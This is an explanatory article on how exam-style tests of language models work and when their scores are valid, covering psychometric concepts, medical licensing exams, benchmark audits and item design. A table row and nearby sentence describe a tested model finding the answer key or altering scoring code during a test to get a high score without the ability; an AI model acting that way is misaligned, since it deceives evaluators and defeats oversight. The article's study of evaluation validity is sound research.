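# Examination-style tests of AI systems, and their validity when the tested AI helps run them

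## What an examination measures and where an AI system can take part in its own

In an examination-style test, researchers judge an AI system's knowledge by giving it questions with known answers, often from an exam written for people, such as a medical licensing exam. Most of the systems tested are language models, which are programs that take in text and compute how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. A language model writes an answer by choosing a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Developers first train the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next fragment well across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. They then train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which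 lets researchers compare models.

People who take an exam normally don't write or grade it. A language model can do both, and developers now use models to write and grade tests, sometimes for the same model that is being tested. Whether the resulting score is still meaningful depends on what makes an exam score meaningful.

### A short history

The comparison with human examinations goes back to the start of the field. Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that a machine might write a sonnet without any thought or feeling behind it. Turing replied that examiners already used an oral examination, the viva voce, to find out whether a person understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his sample, the interrogator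 asks the author of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the author answers that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the author objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator then asks whether Mr Pickwick reminds the author of Christmas, which is also a winter's day. Because the questions build on the answers, a machine could not pass by replaying somebody else's good answers.

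A fixed exam with one right answer per question takes much less work to mark, and it became the usual form. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, has almost 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, some of them from practice material for real exams. OpenAI's GPT-3 got about 44% right, where guessing would give 25%. In the GPT-3 period, Ernest Davis warned in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence* that people who design tests for humans assume the test takers have basic human abilities. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, nevertheless included a long table of results on human exams, and put the model at around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam. Jeremy Roschelle, a learning scientist, responded to headlines about ChatGPT beating law students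 by objecting in Communications of the ACM that test makers choose their questions by trying them out on people. Trying questions out on people does not guarantee that the same questions separate a strong model from a weak one.

Top models now score near the ceiling on many such exams. *Capabilities of GPT-5 on Multimodal Medical Reasoning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered 95% of questions on average in self-assessment exams for the three parts of the US medical licensing exam. An exam can hardly rank the leading models if they all score that high. Developers need more questions and harder ones, and people are slow and expensive at writing and marking them, which is one reason to hand the work to models.

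### Construct, reliability and validity

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) illustrates the basic concepts of testing well. A doctor with a medical degree must pass its three parts, called Steps, to practise in the United States. Step 1 covers the sciences behind medicine, Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK) covers the care of patients under supervision, and Step 3 covers unsupervised practice.

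The exam is meant to measure the ability to apply medical knowledge, which nobody can observe directly. Testing specialists call such a target a construct. *Evidence for Test Validation* (Sireci and Benítez, 2023) traces the term to 1955, when Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl used it for an attribute that theorists postulate in people and assume is reflected in their test performance. The items, meaning the individual questions or tasks with their answer keys or marking guides, provide only a sample of behaviour from which to infer the ability.

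Reliability is the consistency of a score across repeated sittings, equivalent versions of the paper, or different graders. (With a language model, an equivalent version can be as simple as the same question in other words, as Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, notes.) Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error and defines reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences:

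reliability = 1 − (standard error of measurement)² / (standard deviation of scores)²

In its score guidelines, USMLE (2024) puts the standard error of Step 2 CK at about 5 points on a scale from 1 to 300. If one person took many tests on the same content, about two thirds of the scores would fall within 5 points of that person's true score. First-time candidates from US and Canadian schools have a standard deviation of 15 points, so reliability in that group is roughly 1 − 25/225, or 0.89. This is high, but individual scores are still fairly imprecise. USMLE treats two people as likely to differ in proficiency only when their scores are about 16 points apart or more. The 15-point gap between a candidate at the median of 250 and one at 265, who is ahead of 87% of the group, is slightly too small.

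An exam can give reliable scores without measuring what it is meant to measure. A medical exam that asked only for the names of drugs would give consistent scores but leave out most of medicine. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, produced jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and two other professional associations, gives the usual definition of validity, which is the "degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use. Validity therefore depends on how the scores are used, so an exam that provides good evidence for granting a medical licence can provide poor evidence for choosing a surgeon.

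Sireci and Benítez adopt this definition but report that some theorists reject it, arguing that a test's validity has little to do with its use and depends on whether it measures what its makers intend. Lin describes a strict view of this kind from Denny Borsboom and colleagues, in which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the test taker and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. The disagreement matters in practice when the test taker is a machine. Under the strict view, researchers must first establish that a model has something that can properly be called clinical knowledge. Under the *Standards*, researchers can make a more modest claim, for instance that the model will answer further questions of the same type correctly, and provide evidence suited to that claim.

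The *Standards* sort validity evidence into five kinds. One is evidence based on test content, which comes from comparing the items with the construct, usually by asking specialists to rate them. Reading teachers rated more than 1,300 items for an adult proficiency test in Massachusetts on a six-point scale. Of these items, 73% reached the required median rating of 4, and the developers marked the rest for revision or removal. Content evidence for a medical licensing exam starts with a practice analysis, a study of what doctors currently do in their jobs. The National Board of Medical Examiners, a co-sponsor of the USMLE, began a new practice analysis in the last quarter of 2025 (NBME, 2026).

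Response processes are the steps that lead a test taker from question to answer, and researchers study them through interviews, response times and eye movements. Sireci and Benítez describe a quality-of-life survey in Spain and the Netherlands. Interviews showed that Spaniards who rated the importance of *familia* were thinking of relatives well beyond the household, while the Dutch *gezin* means only the nuclear family, so the two sets of answers were not comparable. A similar worry with a medical exam is that a candidate might pick the right diagnosis because a phrase in the case description usually goes with it, without working through the patient's symptoms.

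Evidence about internal structure concerns how a test's items relate to each other. If Step 2 CK measures one broad ability, people who do well on its cardiology items should tend to do well on its paediatrics items too. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many answers, can contradict the developers' account of a test. One test of "computational thinking" was expected to have several dimensions but turned out to measure only one, algorithmic thinking. Evidence about internal structure also covers measurement invariance, the condition that items relate to the construct in the same way in two groups.

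The systematic review *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* found that most research on licensing exams concerns the two remaining kinds, relations to other variables and consequences. For doctors, the obvious outside variable is patient outcomes. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) linked the scores of 1,744 physicians to the records of 150,907 patients who had one of five common conditions, such as pneumonia or heart failure, in 170 Pennsylvania hospitals. The statistical model accounted for differences between hospitals and for factors including the patients' age and other illnesses. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99). About 2.7% of the patients died, so the difference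 amounts to between one and two deaths per thousand patients.

That is modest evidence, because the interval stops just short of 1, the value for no association, and the data contain only practising doctors, so they cannot show how people who failed the exam would have done. USMLE's *New Study* (2023) had announced a similar finding two years earlier, but it used the same hospital data, so it is not separate confirmation. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* objects to the whole line of argument, saying that a hospital team's work is too intricate to credit a patient's outcome to one doctor's score.

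The same article is also relevant to the last kind of evidence, consequences, which covers what happens when people act on scores. Residency programmes, which train new doctors in a specialty, have used USMLE scores to screen applicants, though the exam was never meant to predict success in residency. The article cites a review that found minimal correlation between Step 1 and Step 2 CK scores and measures such as supervisors' ratings, and a study of emergency medicine residents that found a slight benefit from higher scores. USMLE advises against selecting people on small differences in score alone, and since January 2022 it has reported Step 1 only as pass or fail.

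### The chain of an examination

An examination starts from a claim that somebody wants to support, such as that a candidate can care for patients under supervision. Writers produce items that bear on the claim. Administrators give the candidate the items under set conditions, such as a time limit and a list of permitted aids, and the candidate answers. A grader marks the answers against the key or marking guide. A rule turns the marks into a score, and in the USMLE's case it also adjusts for small differences in difficulty between papers. Somebody then interprets the score.

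Interpretation includes setting the passing score, which takes human judgement. USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025) describes how a committee of doctors, medical teachers, people with experience on state medical boards and members of the public raised the passing score from 214 to 218. The four-point increase is smaller than one standard error of measurement, but a candidate who scored 216 would have passed in June 2025 and failed in July.

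An error early in the chain affects every later step. If the answer key is wrong for an item, even a flawless grader will mark the correct answer wrong, and no one can detect the mistake from the final score.

When the candidate is an AI system, most steps of the examination run in software. A program called the harness presents the items, gives the candidate its tools, records the answers and computes the score. Since every step consists of work with text or code, a language model can do any of them.

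| Role of the model | Link in the chain | Work it does there | How it can distort the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item writer | Items | Drafts questions, keys or marking guides | Wrong keys, or questions that happen to suit the candidate |
| Stand-in test taker | Items, before the real sitting | Answers trial questions in place of people, so that developers can estimate difficulty | Estimates that hold for models and fail for people |
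| Examiner | Administration | Puts questions to the candidate and chooses the follow-ups | Follow-ups that miss the candidate's weak points |
| Grader | Marking | Compares answers with the key or guide and awards marks | Marks for wrong answers, or for a familiar style |
| Maintainer of the harness | Administration, recording and scoring | Writes and repairs the test software | A repair that changes which answers count |
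| Reader of the results | Interpretation | Summarises transcripts and explains scores | An account that leaves out failures |
| Candidate that reaches the scorer | Marking and score | Finds the key or alters the scoring code during the test | A high score without the ability |

Developers choose to give a model most of these jobs. Anthropic, for example, has had a Claude model debug the software used to test it. No developer assigns a candidate to gain access to the scorer, but a candidate can do so when the harness fails to block access.

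### The embedded assessor

Lin distinguishes two roles a language model can have in psychological research. It can be a tool for studying something else, for instance by sorting interview transcripts, or it can be the object of study. An embedded assessor, a model that helps assess itself or a closely related model, has both roles at once.

Human testing has a mild version of this problem. Abulela and colleagues did their study within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-sponsors the exam whose value they were checking. But their data on deaths came from a Pennsylvania health-care agency's hospital records, so outsiders can rely on some evidence that the exam's sponsors did not produce. How much of an embedded assessor's evidence outsiders can rely on depends partly on how close the assessor is to the candidate.

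The tested system and the marker are most closely related when they are the same model. One copy answers, and another copy with different instructions marks the answer. If the model learned a wrong dose for some drug in training, the first copy can give that dose and the second can mark it correct.

A related model is one from the same developer or lineage, such as a predecessor, a smaller version, or a model trained on the candidate's output. Using one is convenient because a company testing a new model usually has the previous one at hand. The two models share much of their training but have different weights, so they will have some, but not all, of their errors in common. Finding out how many they share requires measurement.

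An unrelated model, one from another developer, is not strictly an embedded assessor. It can still share training data or errors with the candidate, because developers draw on much of the same web. If a widely copied page gives the wrong dose for a drug, models from both developers may have learned the error.

An invented example shows how much shared errors can matter. Suppose a candidate answers 80 of 100 items correctly, and a grader accepts every correct answer but also one in ten wrong answers. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the candidate's, it will report a score of 82. Now suppose the grader makes the same mistake as the candidate on half of the 20 wrong answers. It accepts those 10, plus one of the other 10, and reports 91. Running the grader again would give the same score, so the result would look reliable. The score is inflated by the same amount whether the shared mistakes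 come from identical weights or from the same bad web page, so the fact that another company made the grader is weak evidence of independence. To find the 11 wrong marks, researchers have to compare the grader's marks with reference marks they have reason to trust, produced by qualified people or a mechanical check.

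## What a human exam score means when the candidate is a model

Even when a medical licensing exam is marked perfectly, a candidate's score is only the number of items answered correctly. Anyone who uses the score still has to judge what it shows about the knowledge and skills that the exam left out. Licensing boards routinely make this judgement about people. The grounds for making it about models are weaker, and several groups of researchers have tried to measure how much weaker.

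### Why a pass supports wider conclusions about a person

An exam samples a small part of a subject and hardly any of the work that goes with it. A doctor who passes Step 2 CK has answered a few hundred multiple-choice questions. A licensing board assumes she can also question a frightened patient and notice when someone looks worse than an hour ago, though the exam tests neither.

It is usually safe to assume that a person who passes a medical exam also has the skills it doesn't test, because years in lecture rooms and on wards teach those skills along with the tested facts. The boards also require a medical degree, so the exam is never the only evidence of competence. Other untested skills, such as remembering in the afternoon what one decided in the morning, are common to nearly all adults, which was the point of Davis's warning about tests designed for people. A model learns medicine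 from text and further training on answers. It may have some of the untested skills too, but its knowledge of the facts is poor evidence that it does.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a formal version of this argument for single concepts. They treat a concept, such as the haiku, as a rule that sorts texts into valid and invalid ones. An interpretation is a function f that labels every relevant text 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid), and f* is the correct one. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S must be f*.

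Keystones can be small because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku's three lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, so one example is enough to expose the mistake. Ten poems, each of which either is or isn't a haiku, can be sorted in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. If people only use four of these, two well-chosen poems can be enough to tell the correct one from the other three. If a test taker might use any of the 1,024, two correct answers leave 256 possibilities, 255 of which are wrong.

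A keystone for people is sure to work for models if the interpretations that models can hold, F_l, are the same as those that people can hold, F_h. When a model answers every question in a keystone correctly but has the wrong interpretation, Mancoridis and colleagues call it "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

To find out how often this happens, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological biases. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by classifying examples, producing examples that met set constraints, and editing a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to rhyme when asked to write in it, and then judged correctly that its own words didn't rhyme.

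The models misclassified about 28% of the examples, a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1. They failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. Production failure rates ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL.

One objection is that a definition is too easy a keystone, since reciting the quadratic formula doesn't show that a student understands it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required several correct classifications to pass the keystone, and found that this improved later performance only modestly. But their standard for later performance was strict. A model had to answer all ten further questions correctly, and a test taker who gets each one right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

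A more serious weakness is that no group of people did the same tasks. The paper gives examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make, but examples can't establish how often people fail. Some labels are also disputable, such as those for psychological biases. Behavioural scientists judged 40 Reddit posts for these, and whether a post about a quarrel shows a particular bias is partly a matter of opinion. The results are good evidence that these models could define concepts they applied unreliably, but weaker evidence that the gap between defining and applying is much larger than it would be in people.

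The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test from Google, with 544 prompts that people find easy, in groups of four closely related ones. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right in single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and variants. Four attempts in a row at 97% would all succeed about 89% of the time, so rare, unrelated slips could explain much of the drop. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, such as counting the mugs without steam in a photograph. Strong models therefore still fail at elementary tasks, but on text they do so much less often than the 2025 figures would suggest.

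### The factor model and measurement invariance

Psychologists had to deal with a similar problem long before language models, whenever they took a test that had worked in one group of people and gave it to another. They usually start from a model of how an answer depends on the construct:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here X_i is the score on item i, and ξ (xi) is the test taker's level of the construct. The loading λ_i is how much the expected score on the item rises when ξ rises by one unit. The intercept α_i is the expected score of a test taker whose ξ is zero, so it reflects how easy the item is. The last term, ε_i, covers everything else that affects the answer, including luck.

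Measurement invariance holds between two groups if test takers with the same value of the construct ξ have the same distribution of scores in both groups. In the factor model, this requires each item to have the same intercept α_i, loading λ_i and distribution of ε_i in both groups. If only the loadings match, researchers can compare how strongly the construct is related to other variables in each group, but they can't compare the groups' scores directly.

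Suppose, for example, that an item is scored out of 10, with α = 5 and λ = 2 for people, and α = 8 and λ = 0.5 for models. We measure ability, ξ, in standard deviations from the human average and ignore chance. A person who scores 8 then has a ξ of 1.5, which is well above average, while a model that scores 8 has a ξ of 0. If both improve by one unit of ξ, the person gains two points and the model gains half a point. Anyone who interprets the model's score as if it were a person's will therefore overestimate its present ability and underestimate its later progress.

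*Position: Stop evaluating AI with human tests* (Sühr et al., 2026; first released in 2025) argues that most claims about models' human-like traits skip this check. Its clearest example is a personality questionnaire. Such questionnaires are often balanced, with half the items for a trait describing a person who has a lot of it and half describing a person who has little. Suppose two items for extraversion are "I am talkative" and "I am full of energy", and two others are "I am quiet" and "I am reserved". Answers run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To score the questionnaire, a psychologist reverses the answers to the second pair by subtracting each from 6.

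A model that strongly agrees with everything gets 5 and 5 on the first pair. On the second pair, its answers of 5 are reverse-scored as 1 and 1. The mean is 3, the middle of the scale, and a researcher who looks only at the mean will report that the model has average extraversion. But the model has claimed to be both talkative and quiet. A person with the same mean would typically have given moderate and consistent answers, so the score describes that person's extraversion but not the model's.

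Real models behave somewhat like this. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compares 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item inventory. People who agreed with items worded in one direction tended to disagree with those worded in the other, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 across five traits. Models that agreed more with one set tended to agree more with the other too, with correlations from 0.61 to 0.81, so they differed mainly in how readily they agreed. The correlations among the ten proprietary models were weaker but still positive, and far from the human range.

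The loadings also differ. In the 2025 version of their paper, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard 60-item personality inventory 100 times. Among 470 people, the item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variation in their answers. For GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation. The researchers acknowledge that 100 runs of one model are an odd substitute for a population of people, and they had to leave out 18 items because GPT-4 always gave the same answer. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, had reached a similar conclusion with three models and two questionnaires, and suggested that the traits may not exist in models at all.

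### What carries over to knowledge tests

The questionnaire trick doesn't work on a knowledge test, because every item has a right answer. A model that always picks option A on a four-option exam will score about 25%, well below an average doctor's score. There is also little doubt that models have something like medical knowledge, since they answer new medical questions correctly. But the condition on α and λ still applies. Two candidates can reach the same total by answering different items correctly, so if different items are hard for people and for models, equal totals may not mean equal knowledge.

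Unlike personality, this is fairly easy to check when exam boards have data on how people answered each item. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, checked it using Spain's January 2026 exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They gave 839 items to GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and to three Claude models, each with two different prompts. The best of the 12 configurations got 94.8% right.

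They then compared each item's facility, the share of test takers who answer it correctly, in people and in models. The rank correlation was 0.40. Some disagreement is unavoidable because items that every model gets right can't be ranked against each other, and all 12 configurations got the same 81% of the compared items right. To account for this, they simulated models that had the same kind of ability as people and a uniform advantage over them. The simulation predicted a correlation of 0.63 (range 0.59 to 0.66), well above the actual figure. Some items are therefore relatively easier for models than for people, and others relatively harder. In the factor model, this means that α differs from item to item and that models don't simply have more ξ than people.

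The study found little sign that models exploit clues in the wording. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 34.6%, a classifier that used only surface features did no better, and it remained uncertain whether those features were related to the models' correct answers. The models' odds of answering correctly were about a third as high on items with an image as on other items, even when they received the image. A doctor who passes can normally read an X-ray, and the pass mark relies on that, but a model can get most of the image items wrong and make up the marks elsewhere.

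The study covers one year's exams and four models from two developers, with a single run of each configuration. But it has the human data that Mancoridis and colleagues lacked, and it tests the models on the exams themselves.

Percentiles are also hard to interpret because they depend on who else sat the exam. When OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, many people took this to mean the top tenth of aspiring lawyers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that the score was near the 90th percentile when compared with February sittings in Illinois, where many candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, but below the 69th when compared with a July sitting. He estimated that it was around the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers and around the 48th among those who passed.

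GPT-4's bar exam score stays the same whichever group of test takers it is compared with, but its percentile changes. "Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance" places its essays at about the 42nd percentile of first-time takers and the 15th of those who passed. The multiple-choice part had hidden this weakness in the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's daily work. The right comparison group depends on the claim. Saying that GPT-4 scored in the "top tenth" doesn't answer any question a client would ask. Somebody who wants to know whether a model writes as well as a practising lawyer needs the essay percentile among those who passed.

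### Whether abilities go together in models

In people, scores on almost all tests of mental ability correlate positively. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, and it is one reason we expect someone who does well on one test to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac found the same pattern in models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Across 591 models, the average correlation between twelve tests was 0.73, according to the summary in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026).

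These correlations support wide conclusions less well than they seem to, because they have a different cause in models than in people. Larger models, with more weights and more training, do better at nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that nothing in human populations corresponds to this, so researchers using methods developed for people can mistake a model's size for an ability. In a standard factor analysis of scores from a public leaderboard, one factor explained 72% of the shared variation between tests, and it correlated with the number of weights. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

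A correlation of 0.48 is still substantial, so size isn't the whole explanation. In Kearns's statistical model, size affects a few abilities, which in turn affect the scores, and the model allows for measurement error. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis did and predicted results on unfamiliar tests more accurately than methods based on size trends. A benchmark score can therefore be evidence of an ability beyond the benchmark, but only if the analysis accounts for size.

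Adjusting for size is hard with the newest models because developers seldom publish the number of weights. Zhu used release dates instead. Across 96 model configurations with scores on twelve benchmarks, one factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variation, and release date explained half of the differences in that factor. Adjusting for the date lowered the factor's share by 14.9 percentage points. Much of what looks like general ability in such tables is the steady improvement of models over time, though some of that improvement is real ability.

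Comparing models directly with people requires giving both the same tests. *CogBattery* (2026) adapts tasks from cognitive psychology to text and gives them to 54 models from 23 families. The strongest dimension in the models' scores explained 39% of the variation and correlated at about 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. Psychologists group such tasks by the ability they are supposed to draw on. Scores from 345 people followed these groups to some extent, while the models' scores did not. But the difference in how closely they followed the groups was 0.18, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.37, so the data are compatible with no difference. In a comparison with two other sets of human data, one pair of tasks correlated at 0.44 in models and 0.06 in people. These results are at best suggestive evidence that abilities are organised differently in models.

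Even if models' scores on an exam correlated perfectly with their scores on practical tasks, we could not conclude that a model that passes is competent, as we do with people. A correlation shows that models which do better on one test also do better on another, but not whether any of them does well enough. Imagine five models that score between 80% and 98% on a licensing exam and between 5% and 9% on reading X-rays, in the same order. The correlation is perfect, but none of them can read an X-ray. For people we know the levels as well as the correlation, because we have watched generations of successful candidates go on to practise. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which models showed very high verbal reasoning ability but struggled with visual and numerical puzzles, a much more uneven profile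 than a clinician would expect from a person with such verbal scores.

The same question arises within a single exam. MMLU reports one average over 57 subjects, and Sühr and colleagues point out that it has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A plain average gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry simply because it has more questions. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) examined what goes into that average, using the answers of 1,000 open models to all 14,042 test questions. They estimated how hard each question was for the models with item response theory, a family of methods that estimate question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Then they separated the science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) subjects from the rest, following the MMLU designers' own division.

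The two abilities correlated at 0.965, so they differ very slightly, and the difference matters most to somebody choosing among top models. Of the 50 models that were best at STEM, 11 would drop out of a top 50 based on the overall average, because more than three quarters of the questions are non-STEM.

Paquin and Jain also looked for features of the text that make a question hard. One difference held up under all their statistical corrections: a higher density of names, such as those of people, places and organisations, made STEM questions harder but not others. They conclude that MMLU mainly measures fact retrieval and that its average score mixes retrieval with reasoning.

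The data support the more modest conclusion that a buyer who needs a model for engineering should look at the engineering scores. All nine text features together explain 3.57% of the variation in difficulty, and the split between STEM and other subjects is only a rough stand-in for the split between reasoning and recall (college biology needs a good memory, and formal logic, which counts as non-STEM, needs inference). The 1,000 models also include many near-copies, with only 50 distinct combinations of model family and size. Because the audit compares groups of questions and has no human test takers, it can't show whether MMLU works differently for models than for people. The paper describes the audit as an analogue of a test for measurement invariance, not the test itself.

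### The dispute over human tests

Sühr and colleagues draw the most radical conclusion, that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. They argue that a human exam is calibrated on a particular population, and that reading a model's score as a human trait mistakes what kind of thing is being measured. They would rather start with how models actually differ from each other and build constructs from those differences. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) takes a step in this direction by examining which dimensions appear when many models answer human questionnaires, without assuming that they will match the human ones.

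*AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, a position paper by Yan Zhuang and colleagues, objects to fixed benchmarks that count every question equally. Some questions are mislabelled, some are too easy to separate any two models, and a few are very informative. Human testing has methods for estimating these properties and for choosing the next question based on previous answers, and Zhuang and colleagues want AI evaluation to adopt them.

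The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Zhuang and colleagues mainly want to apply the methods of human testing to AI, while Sühr and colleagues object to giving AI existing human tests and interpreting the scores as they would for people. Sühr and colleagues say that new tests for AI could build on existing frameworks from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. They also accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, though they think such rankings stay consistent across tasks only when the models learned from the same data.

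Researchers still disagree about whether the borrowed methods work without a proper population. Psychologists calibrate a test for people by trying it on a sample that represents those who will take it. Nobody knows what a representative sample of models would be. Paquin and Jain's thousand models show the difficulty, since counting every near-copy of a popular model lets its peculiarities strongly influence any statistic about models in general. The population also changes every few months, as developers release models that easily answer last year's hard questions. Zhuang and colleagues can reply that calibration can be repeated as often as necessary, and that even an imperfect estimate of difficulty is better than assuming all questions are equally hard. This seems right for ranking models, but it doesn't support the claim that a model and a person with equal scores have equal knowledge.

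Human exams also have an advantage over tests made only for AI, because specialists have checked that the exams' content matches a profession and thousands of people have answered the same questions under exam conditions. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón could compare how difficult the questions were for humans and machines only because they had both sets of answers. A good compromise is to keep using human exams but stop assuming that a score means the same for a model as for a person. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) favours a similar approach, which combines the large scale of AI benchmarks with the more careful design of psychological tests, because a raw benchmark score doesn't show which capabilities a system has.

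### Three claims that a score might support

How much this matters depends on what someone wants to claim. People tend to conflate three claims when they report that a model has passed an exam.

The weakest claim is that the model can answer these questions and others of the same kind. Mancoridis and colleagues accept this claim even for models with potemkin understanding. If a model gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right, we should expect about 95% on another random sample from the same source. The claim doesn't assume that the model resembles a person, but it does require a correct answer key, enough questions for a precise estimate, and repeated runs with reworded questions to check that the score is stable. It also requires evidence against contamination (questions or answers appearing in the training data), since a model that has memorised one sample may do worse on the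 next.

A stronger claim is that the model knows the subject. More questions from the same exam do little to support this claim, because they share the exam's format and gaps. Researchers need to test the same knowledge in several ways, for instance by asking a model to explain when a drug is dangerous, spot the danger in a patient's list of medicines, and then make the list safe. They should also score each part of the subject separately, since an average can hide a failure in one part. To claim that the model knows as much as a doctor with the same score, researchers also need evidence of measurement invariance, and the Spanish exams give some evidence against invariance.

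The strongest claim is that the model can do the job. For doctors, the link between exam scores and patient deaths in Pennsylvania supports a small part of this claim, and medical school and supervised practice support much of the rest. The committee that set the passing score of 218 on Step 2 CK was judging how much tested knowledge is enough for someone who has also been through medical school. It had no reason to consider how much would be enough for a candidate without that training.

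Developers have built benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as writing professional documents or using software tools to serve a bank's customers. Zhu tested whether four such benchmarks measure anything that academic and technical tests miss. In a factor analysis, Zhu found no separate ability for economic work. When Zhu predicted a model's score on each work benchmark from its scores on the others, three factors did slightly better than one. They reduced squared error by 0.037, with scores scaled to a variance of 1, but one factor did better with another class of prediction method. The same three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks. So the work benchmarks rank models much as exams do, and a company that knows how a model performs on difficult exams learns only a little more about its rank from them.

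A banking benchmark can still be informative even if exam results predict a model's rank on it, because the bank also needs to know whether the model completes 40% or 95% of the requests. But the benchmark only measures how the model does with simulated customers. To support a claim about how the model would do the job, the bank would have to try it on the bank's own requests, with the tools and staff supervision it plans to use, and compare the model's errors and their costs with those of the people who do the work now.

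## Adapting, protecting and asking the questions

Even the modest claim that a model can answer similar questions is unreliable if the model picked up a clue in the wording, saw the question in training or found the answer online during the test. Errors in the answer key also distort the score. Test makers can reduce all of these risks, but some remedies conflict.

### Adapting one question

In an invented question in the style of a medical licensing exam, a 72-year-old woman takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and a year of regular blood tests has shown that her dose is right. Five days ago she started trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, for a bladder infection. Now her gums bleed and she has bruises on both arms. The candidate must choose the most likely cause from four options: vitamin C deficiency, a missed dose of warfarin, a viral infection, or "the antibiotic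 has slowed the breakdown of warfarin in her liver and so strengthened its effect". The last option is correct.

The writer should start by stating the construct. Suppose it is the ability to notice that a new drug has changed the effect of an old one, and to respond safely. The question then covers only half of the construct, because the candidate never has to decide what to do.

The writer then looks for cues. The correct option is the longest and the only one that mentions both drugs. Medical texts often mention the two together to warn of bleeding, so a model can also reach the answer by association and ignore the patient. Writing better wrong options helps, and so does adding more of them. MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with images, does both. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6, the test's makers removed questions that a candidate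 could solve from the text alone, raised the number of options from four to ten, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 10%, and added a version in which the whole question appears inside an image.

Equivalent variants keep the reasoning and the answer but change the surface details. The patient might become a man of 58 who takes metronidazole, another antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect, for an infected tooth. A contrasting variant changes the answer. If the new drug is rifampicin, an antibiotic that speeds up the breakdown of warfarin, the patient's blood will clot too easily after some weeks. A model that has only learned to associate warfarin and antibiotics with bleeding will get this variant wrong.

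The writer also has to decide which tools the candidate may use. A doctor sits the exam without reference books but can look up drug interactions at work, so scores with and without a database support different claims. On FigQA, a test of reading figures from biology papers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% unaided and 78.3% with a simple tool for cropping images. Human experts scored 77%, so the model beat them only when it had the cropping tool.

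Reasoning time is also a kind of permitted aid, but more of it doesn't always help. On MCP-Atlas, a test of software tool use, the same model scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at maximum effort. Anthropic put the lower figure in its main table to avoid choosing the better setting after seeing the results.

If the writer removes the answer options because they contain cues, the question needs a marking guide that defines a full answer. The guide might give one mark each for naming the interaction, saying that it has strengthened the warfarin's effect, ordering an urgent clotting test, and stopping the warfarin until the result arrives. An answer that tells the patient to take more warfarin should get no marks, whatever else it contains.

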